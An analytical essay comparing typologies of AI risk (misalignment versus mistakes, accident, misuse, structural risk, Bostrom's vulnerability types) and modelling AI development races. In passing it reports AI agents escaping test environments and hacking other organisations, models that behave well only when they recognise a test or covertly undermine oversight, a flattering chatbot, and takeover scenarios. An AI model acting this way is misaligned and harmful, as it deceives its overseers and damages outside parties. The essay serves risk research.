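Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knows. Misalignment occurs when a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for example by giving a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong. A mistake occurs when the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause a power cut because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

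"Know" has an unusually broad meaning here. A system counts as knowing about a harm if the reason for it is intrinsic, meaning that it lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it. Even if the system can't put the reason into words, it is enough that researchers could train a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. For example, an AI system that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

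This definition makes misalignment a very large category. It includes a system that rejects loan applications from minority groups because of a learned bias, even if it has no plan to discriminate, and a trading system whose training has led it to "honestly believe" that its fraud is legitimate. Shah and colleagues explicitly compare unconscious bias with knowing discrimination, although most people would not say that someone with an unconscious bias discriminates knowingly.

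They draw the line here partly because researchers can in principle find a cause inside the model by examining the model. To assess misuse, mistakes or structural risks, researchers also have to look at how and where people use it.

The boundary is still hard to draw in some cases. For example, an AI system took a sarcastic remark seriously and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. Shah and colleagues classify this as a mistake, but the system's training data probably contained plenty of evidence that people should not eat glue, so the cause may have been at least partly intrinsic.

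The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also divides malfunctions into two kinds, reliability challenges and loss of control, but on a different basis. Reliability challenges include invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Shah and colleagues would classify a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users as misaligned, but it would fit better under reliability in the report because its owners can still switch it off.

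### Sorting by remedy

Each of the four areas in the Google DeepMind paper has its own mitigations, measures that make harm less likely or less severe. If the adversary is a human user, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict who may use it, watch for suspicious behaviour and stop thieves from copying it. If the adversary may be the AI system itself, the developer needs better ways to judge the quality of its work, including help from other AI systems. The developer can also treat the model like an employee who might be disloyal, and limit what it can do.

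Mistakes involve no adversary, so Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to work well against them. Developers can test a system thoroughly, introduce it in stages and keep it out of situations where a single error would be disastrous. They can also use a "shield", a separate system that checks each action before the AI carries it out. Engineers have used one to keep a data centre within safe limits while an AI system controlled its cooling. Making the AI more capable should also help.

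Their test for structural risk is close to the 2019 test, but it also counts AI systems as agents. A harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. They also require that its cause last long enough for people to counteract it in principle. This time condition suits their examples, such as people gradually handing over political and economic decisions to AI. A remedy often requires new norms or institutions, which one company cannot create.

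The paper therefore concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside because a developer can do little about them, and mistakes because they think these are much less likely to cause severe harm. One exception they mention is military AI, where the stakes are extreme and competition could lead to deployment despite the risks, so a mistake there would also have a structural cause.

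Sorting by remedy makes sense for a company, but the remedies overlap more than the categories suggest. Monitoring and access controls appear in the plans for both misuse and misalignment. Some cases also involve both, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. Shah and colleagues expect that combining the measures for each would usually still help in such cases.

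Defining risks from the developer's point of view leaves a larger gap. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent. If a government built an AI system to attack civilians and it worked as planned, the attack would fit neither definition, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call it misuse. A regulator would need a category for such an attack, even though a company planning its own safeguards may not.

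### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to the two older categories for a different reason. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and without properly accounting for the harm to others, as he would with any unregulated technology that has large externalities. If this led to a catastrophe, he thinks "accident" would wrongly suggest that nobody could have predicted it, and "misuse" would wrongly suggest that someone malicious wanted it to happen. He argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.

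Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, replied in the comments that "accident" does not have to excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, the word "structural" sounds like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. But he agreed with Krueger that "accident" can imply that no one is to blame in situations that do not involve releasing a product.

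Krueger called this a good point. But he worried that if people think of the risk as a developer's accident, they will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

Another commenter, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, pointed out that President Carter's commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island" assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted a simple word for harm that an AI system's designers never wanted. In his experience, newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that someone would use it to do that, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise. On the other side, a commenter noted that people in road safety are abandoning "accident" because it makes a crash sound like nobody's fault.

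Shah and Byrnes have the stronger argument about the word "accident". English speakers often use it for harm that was somebody's fault, so calling a harm an accident does not by itself excuse a negligent company. But some people clearly hear it as an excuse, and "unintended harm", which is close to a term Krueger suggested, would avoid the problem.

Krueger later explained that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only options. This objection is stronger, and Byrnes agreed with it. He imagined a war in which both sides use advanced AI, each system does what its generals want, and the fighting wipes out humanity. By his definitions, this would be neither an accident nor misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made much the same criticism in 2019, and most later classifications include a category for wider conditions.

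Krueger's claim that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural is harder to assess. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post he recommends as an introduction, cautions that people use the term for several different ideas, and that anyone making a claim about its share of the risk has to specify which one they mean. If structure is a perspective on risk, the same catastrophe can count as both an accident and structural, and the shares for accidents, misuse and structure could add up to far more than 100%.

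Negligence still has no category of its own. Sebastian Farquhar, who later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, suggested in the comments that negligent but unintended harm falls between accident and misuse. It may be better to treat negligence as a separate question of what the people responsible foresaw and how much care they took. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg had already allowed for this in 2020 with a category for people who foresee a harm but do not intend it.

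A recent lawsuit shows why the question matters. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The attorney general accepts that the agent acted on its own but calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

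If these allegations are true, this was the kind of negligent, unintended harm that Krueger had in mind, though on a far smaller scale. The attorney general has blamed OpenAI even though it did not intend the attack, which supports Shah. But a judge who knew only that the attack was unintended would know very little about whether OpenAI was at fault.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This might mean the problem is technically hard, the labs are under similar pressure to move fast, or both. Greater caution at OpenAI might have prevented this attack but left much of the risk that some company's agent would do something similar, so one company's negligence and a structural cause can both help explain the attack. The attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question, which would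 change other companies' incentives if they expected the same treatment.

Under Google DeepMind's definitions, the attack would probably count as misalignment, depending on why the agent did it. The label would not depend on how careful OpenAI was, because the definition concerns what the AI system knew. That is reasonable for engineers, who can use the same safeguards whether or not anyone was at fault for the last failure, but a court has to decide whether someone was.

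## Is an AI accident the same as a technology with a hidden danger?

Bostrom's typology has a category, the Type-0 vulnerability, for disasters that the people responsible did not foresee. Nobody intends the harm in these disasters or in accidents, but the Type-0 category is much narrower because it excludes harm that those people did foresee. If an AI system escaped human control and killed a billion people against its developer's wishes, the event would be an accident under the triad but probably not a Type-0 vulnerability.

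### Trinity and Castle Bravo

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures unprecedented in the Earth's history. These conditions, similar to those at the centre of the sun, might start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations. These indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first nuclear test, Trinity, confirmed this in 1945. The report Oppenheimer had commissioned, which Bostrom dates to 1946, still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

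American scientists made a similar calculation before the Castle Bravo test of 1954 and got it wrong. The bomb, an early hydrogen bomb, contained two forms of lithium, and they assumed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. They expected 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. But lithium-7 contributed even more energy than lithium-6, and the bomb released 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion wrecked much of the test equipment, and the fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

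Bostrom thinks we may have been lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about Trinity. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, and this had been as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7, life on Earth would have ended in 1945. He calls this imaginary disaster "Castle Bravissimo".

A technology has a Type-0 vulnerability when it carries a hidden risk that makes unintended devastation the default outcome of discovering the technology. Bostrom notes that Type-0 could be seen as the limiting case of Type-1. The more destructive a Type-1 technology is, the fewer attackers it takes to cause devastation, and in Type-0 the number falls to zero. In that case, responsible people give the technology ordinary scrutiny, decide to use it, and accidentally set off the disaster.

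Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerabilities need different remedies from his other three types. Screening laboratory staff for malice would not have stopped the physicists at Trinity, who had no wish to burn the atmosphere. Better policing would not help either, because a well-governed world could make the same mistake. Type-0 is the only one of the four types whose definition does not refer to the semi-anarchic default condition.

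### Would coordinated actors have gone ahead?

Bostrom argues that rivalry can help cause a disaster that nobody wanted. He imagines that careful calculations had shown a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that a 1% risk would not stop Hitler, so they might have tested the bomb anyway to make a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely. If the atmosphere had then ignited, the cause would have been partly bad luck and partly the rivalry with Germany.

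Bostrom classifies this version as a Type-2a vulnerability, like the safe first strike, except that the devastation depends on chance. He adds that the Americans' fear might have been somewhat misplaced. An account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and that this may have made Hitler less enthusiastic about the bomb.

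To keep such cases out of Type-0, Bostrom requires the disaster to come from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. The key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been adequately coordinated, because they wrongly believed that doing so would do more good than harm. Applying this criterion means asking whether the rivals would still have run the test, with the same technology, if they could have made a reliable agreement.

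Bostrom's clearer example of a hidden danger is "surprising strangelets". Physicists have speculated that strange matter, which contains a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks, might be more stable than ordinary matter. If so, a particle collider might produce a small clump of it, called a strangelet, that would convert every atomic nucleus it absorbed until the whole planet had turned into strange matter. Analysts judged the chance of this to be practically zero, so a world government would probably have approved the experiment, as national governments did.

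### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A tiny estimate of risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

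Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only, say, one in a thousand. The total risk is then 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and about 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

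The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted. They divide the possible errors into three kinds. A calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. A model can leave something out, as the Castle Bravo scientists left out lithium-7. Or the underlying theory can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within.

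The safety case for a real collider had such a flaw. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying stars, and calculated a risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and calculated an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year, but the collider had already been running for five years on the basis of the flawed report.

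Ord and colleagues argue that an unreliable argument for a near-zero probability can't have overstated the danger by much, because the true probability can be only slightly lower. Correcting for possible flaws in an argument hardly changes a moderate probability. It might turn 10% into 10.001%. The correction matters far more for the extraordinarily small probabilities some physicists have used. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

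Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid every action that nobody can prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but without any plausible mechanism, refusing to drop it is just as likely to be disastrous. They also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

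For Type-0, their calculation helps explain how sensible, well-coordinated people could cause a catastrophe without ignoring a warning. They would only have to accept at face value a safety argument whose conclusion was more precise than its reliability could justify. Bostrom uses the point to argue that if a collider did destroy the Earth, a hidden flaw in the analysis would be a far more likely explanation than an event with a negligible chance happening anyway.

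### Four disasters that nobody intends

The comparison with AI accidents is clearer if we ask separately whether the danger was hidden and whether well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead. In each of the table's imaginary examples, an AI system does something nobody intended and devastates civilization.

| | Coordinated actors would have gone ahead | Coordinated actors would have waited |
|---|---|---|
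| The danger was hidden | Type-0: every leading developer and government agrees that a system is safe, and they are all wrong | Ambiguous: rival developers skip a year of tests that would have revealed the flaw |
| The danger was known | No clear type: governments jointly accept a small risk for the sake of a great benefit, and are unlucky | Type-2a: developers who would all prefer to wait launch anyway, because each fears losing its lead |

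Under the triad, all four are accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could add that both cases in the right-hand column have a structural cause and still count them as accidents. Bostrom's scheme puts only the top left case clearly in Type-0. The case of the governments that knowingly accept a small risk and are unlucky fits his definition poorly, because they overlooked nothing and devastation was never the default outcome of their choice. The case of the developers who skip the tests resembles the original "Castle Bravissimo", which Bostrom considers ambiguous because it is unclear how much of the disaster to blame on miscalculation and how much on rivalry.

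Bostrom puts the case at the bottom right in Type-2a. In note 29 of his paper, he gives a race to build superintelligence as a real-world version of the Manhattan Project's dilemma. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks, a situation that researchers have also modelled as a game. If the developer launches and loses control, the outcome is unintended, as in a car crash, but the developer knew about the risk and had an incentive to take it.

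### Is the danger from misaligned AI still hidden?

By late 2026 it is hard to describe catastrophic misalignment as a hidden danger. On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" and attacks by AI agents. One witness was Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Painter (2026) says in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that he discussed the attack on Hugging Face and patterns of risk across the industry.

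AI companies also publish estimates of the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on models that might misuse their access to an organisation's systems. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not noticed. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

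In October, three METR researchers reviewed this section of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing.

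If a later model escaped control and caused a catastrophe, its developer could hardly say that nobody had thought of it. The METR researchers agreed with the low rating because the model's capabilities were limited, and AI companies are trying to make their models more capable.

That leaves the coordination test. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. This suggests that at least some key actors would wait if they could rely on the others to do the same. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the leaders Cotra refers to, but critics complain that the company has dropped its commitments to slow or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance that its models are safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic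 Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defends this change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argues that a company has far more influence on the industry's safety if it is at the frontier. This is close to the dilemma in Bostrom's note, and it makes Type-2a the better category for a catastrophe under these conditions.

Cotra also notes, however, that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, so competition has not made caution impossible. Some developers may sincerely believe that the benefits of going ahead outweigh the risks, and an agreement would not change their minds. If every key actor believed this and was wrong, the disaster would pass the coordination test for Type-0 despite years of public warnings. Bostrom's definition does not settle whether a danger is still "hidden" when the people in charge have heard about it but do not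 believe it.

### Unknown failures within a known danger

A good argument for keeping misalignment closer to Type-0 is that people can know a technology is dangerous in general without knowing how it will fail. The scientists at Castle Bravo knew that a hydrogen bomb was dangerous, but they did not foresee that lithium-7 would increase the yield.

Anthropic had a similar experience on a much smaller scale. In 2026 it looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found a set that the search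 had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The wider search is reassuring about that kind of incident, but the first search missed one even though Anthropic was looking for this specific problem.

An oversight also undermined one of Anthropic's safety arguments. Its February risk report left out the platforms on which contractors chat with its models to provide feedback, where the filters that block help with biological weapons were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. But the company retrospectively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered. Although the gap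 concerned misuse rather than misalignment, it was the kind of flaw that Ord and colleagues had in mind.

A misaligned model could be harder to check than a bomb or a collider, because it might behave well only when it recognises a test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that misaligned reasoning could in theory go undetected by Anthropic's evaluations. In its March 2026 review of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR was concerned that models' awareness of being tested might weaken the results. Cotra adds that training may simply teach models to do well on the benchmarks companies use to measure alignment.

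Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider did this for black holes. It argued that they would evaporate, that any which did not evaporate could not lose their electric charge in the way the danger required, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Anthropic's report also contains many arguments, but several depend on its first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If that claim is false, a lack of observed misalignment is much weaker evidence that there is none. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

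As a hypothetical example, if a safety argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is flawed, then the total risk is about 1.1%, or eleven times the original estimate.

A danger is not Type-0 just because its mechanism is unknown. In Bostrom's 1% version of the Trinity story, the physicists knew only that the atmosphere might ignite, and that was enough to make waiting attractive. Developers who understand that their safety arguments may be flawed are in a similar position. They can include the chance of an unknown failure in their estimate of the risk. If the total is high enough that they would all prefer to wait, competition is part of the reason they go ahead.

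The case for Type-0 is stronger if AI developers do wait. Bostrom asks in a note why, if the Manhattan Project would have wanted a ten-year delay, it should not have wanted a permanent one. Suppose AI developers agreed to pause for ten years, improved their tests, found nothing wrong and then jointly released a misaligned system that had learned to pass every test. Their agreement would have ended the race, but they still would not have found the flaw. The same kind of misalignment could therefore be a Type-2a vulnerability during a race and Type-0 after a successful pause.

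### What each label leaves out

Calling a disaster an "accident" doesn't show whether anyone knew of the danger or why they accepted it, and neither does dividing accidents into misalignment and mistakes. The label "Type-0" describes what the decision-makers believed but reveals little about how hard they had looked. Bostrom assumes an "ordinary amount of scrutiny", which may be too little, as the five years of collider experiments that relied on a flawed report suggest. He concedes that even his strangelet example may involve some failure of coordination. The people who allocate physics funding may care more about curiosity and less about safety than the public that pays for it, and countries may build colliders partly for prestige. Someone who blamed the resulting disaster on bad luck would miss the chance to change who approves such experiments.

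"Type-2a" covers both a nuclear first strike and the premature launch of a superintelligence, although the technology works as intended in the first case and fails in the second because the AI is misaligned. Making missiles more accurate could increase the temptation to strike first, but a reliable method of alignment could prevent the AI disaster even if developers never stopped competing.

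## Are structural AI risks the same as dangers created by bad incentives?

Bostrom's Type-2 vulnerabilities and the triad's structural risks both involve situations that give ordinary, competent people reasons to do dangerous things. The two categories overlap a great deal, but neither contains the other. A Type-2 vulnerability requires an incentive and a devastating result, while structural risks can also come from confusion or mistrust and include much smaller harms. Type-2 also covers some disasters that one powerful person could prevent by behaving differently, and these would not be structural under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

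### How AI could make a nuclear first strike tempting

The clearest overlap is that both 2019 texts mention the danger that AI could help one country find another's nuclear weapons, including the submarines that would otherwise survive to retaliate.

Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and its rival has a 50% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all ten is about 0.1%. If AI raised the chance for each submarine to 90%, by searching far more sensor data than human analysts could, the chance of finding all ten would be 35%. At 99% per submarine it would be 90%. (These figures treat each search as independent. A breakthrough in sensors might expose every submarine at once.)

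Better tracking of enemy submarines gives a government more reason to strike first in a crisis. Suppose it would suffer 100 units of harm if the enemy struck first, and 80 if it struck first itself, because enough enemy submarines would survive to retaliate. If waiting leads either to an enemy strike or to peace, the government has reason to strike only if it thinks an enemy strike is more than 80% likely. If it could destroy nearly all the submarines, reducing the harm from striking first to 10, it would have reason to strike if it thought an enemy strike was more than 10% likely. An enemy with similar technology can make the same calculation, and one without it may want to fire its missiles before it loses them, so each side's fear of being attacked increases the other's.

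Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the resulting war might not involve AI systems at all, although AI would have made it more likely. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, argues that deterrence could collapse if countries merely suspected that a rival could find the weapons.

It is unclear how strong these pressures are in practice. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a time during the Cold War, the United States knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. If so, a safe first strike may have been closer to possible than most strategists thought, yet no war followed. Experts also disagree about how lucky the world was to avoid nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to one at between one in three and one in two, but some prominent scholars think the risk was always very low.

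### Why two developers might launch when both would rather wait

AI developers could face a similar problem even if none of them wants to attack anyone. Suppose companies A and B are each building a powerful AI system, and each can launch it early or wait until it is safer. The payoffs in the table are illustrative.

| | B waits | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 20, B gets 70 |
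| A launches early | A gets 70, B gets 20 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B waits, A gets 70 by launching and 50 by waiting. If B launches, A gets 30 by launching and 20 by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by launching, and the same is true for B. So both launch and get 30, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if both waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The game meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk. If A appointed a more cautious chief executive who insisted on waiting, B would still launch, and the world would still face an unsafe system. A penalty of more than 20 for launching early would make waiting the better choice for both companies, because launching would then bring less than 50 against a rival that waits and less than 10 against one that launches.

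The result depends on the payoffs, and some researchers think the usual assumptions about them are wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, partly because racing makes rivals more likely to race and partly because people may overestimate the benefits of winning.

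The risk of a shared catastrophe can also change the companies' incentives. Suppose that an early launch by one or both companies lowers each company's payoff by a further 25, because it might cause a disaster that neither would escape. A company that launches while its rival waits now gets only 45, so each would wait if it were sure the other would too. But if the rival launches, a company takes the extra loss whether or not it launches too, so launching is still better by 10. Each company should wait only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

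The worse the catastrophe would be, the less the companies need to trust each other in order to wait. If the extra loss were 110, each company would only have to be more than 10% sure that the other would wait. But however large the loss, if each company expects the other to launch, neither can do better by waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, in which the advantage of being first leads rivals to deploy AI early "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". In the simple game, the trap depends on assuming that a second launch adds no danger. If it did, each company would have more reason to wait.

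### What makes a race more dangerous

Besides choosing when to launch, developers choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

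A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. These balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

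The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated from the model's formulas. At that value, the gap between the most and least capable teams can be twice the advantage a team would gain by abandoning safety altogether.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
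| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, so does knowledge about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader can be careful without endangering its lead only if no rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, merge, or choose technical approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage.

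Their model is a single contest, so no team can respond to seeing a rival slow down. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) added this possibility in *Racing to Ruin*, where each of two firms keeps improving its technology until it decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and no new risk arises once both have stopped. While the risk is low, each firm wants to continue whatever the other does, but once it is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does.

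If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because either firm can stop and rely on the other to follow. But if finding out takes long enough, or if each suspects that the other is irrational and will never stop, both may race until disaster strikes.

Learning about a rival's capability can therefore make a race more dangerous, while learning quickly that a rival has stopped usually makes it safer. Fudenberg and Koh find an exception at moderate levels of trust, where faster news can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

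Some AI leaders say they are in this position. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are only weak evidence that the companies have a coordination problem, because a company risks little by promising restraint on a condition it does not expect its rivals to meet.

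### A few powerful actors or very many weak ones

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural category covers both a race between two companies and pollution by billions of people. Bostrom puts the first in Type-2a and the second in Type-2b. Two companies or governments can negotiate, monitor each other and respond to what they see, which billions of consumers cannot do. A few people who ignore the rules hardly matter in Type-2b, but a single powerful actor who ignores them in Type-2a might cause the whole disaster. Bostrom thinks one actor being more careful may not help much with Type-2a and does essentially nothing for Type-2b.

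The nuclear crisis and the AI race are both Type-2a. AI dangers that fit Type-2b are harder to find, but researchers have proposed two that come close.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones. In the latter, smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases and of nuclear weapons. The nuclear example shows that an accumulative risk need not be Type-2b, since only a few states build nuclear weapons, whereas almost everyone contributes to greenhouse gases.

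Kasirzadeh's main scenario, set in 2040, also mixes several of Bostrom's types. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, which could be Type-2b if many employers each replaced a few workers to save money. Criminals also use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, which is misuse, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, which might be a Type-1 vulnerability. The accumulative hypothesis is mainly about how a catastrophe develops over time, and less about who causes it.

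*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is closer to Type-2b. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, for example, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more tasks, these institutions have reasons to use it instead. Each replacement may do little harm, but together they could leave most people without wages, bargaining power or political influence. No AI system would have to rebel or seize power suddenly. This outcome is not inevitable, because people might prevent it by keeping ownership of AI systems and using them to defend their interests.

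The incentives and the number of actors fit Bostrom's definition of Type-2b, but the outcome may not. Humans could lose their influence while world output rose and nobody died, which would not count as civilizational devastation. Bostrom also describes a version of his hypothesis about existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A permanent loss of human control would probably fit that version. It would count as civilizational devastation only if the consequences were much worse, for example if governments no longer needed people and let very large numbers of them starve.

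In note 48, Bostrom considers a more violent possibility that also depends on rulers no longer needing their people. He imagines a group of governments that together devastate civilization by killing their own populations. Today a ruler who tried this would probably provoke a revolt and wreck the economy. A centralized AI police force could prevent the revolt, and robots that replaced human workers could keep the economy running.

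Bostrom adds that the same technology would often weaken the motive. A ruler with a reliable AI police force could stay in power without killing anyone, and an automated economy might be so rich that a small share of its income would give every citizen a high standard of living. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if the ruler is willing to share.

Bostrom calls this a special case of Type-2a, but it differs from a race because if one ruler changed their mind, many people in that country would live, whatever other governments did. Under the triad it would be misuse, as would another of Bostrom's examples, in which new technology makes land or raw materials so valuable that a country could profit from a nuclear war of conquest. A single powerful actor can have an incentive to cause harm even without pressure from competitors.

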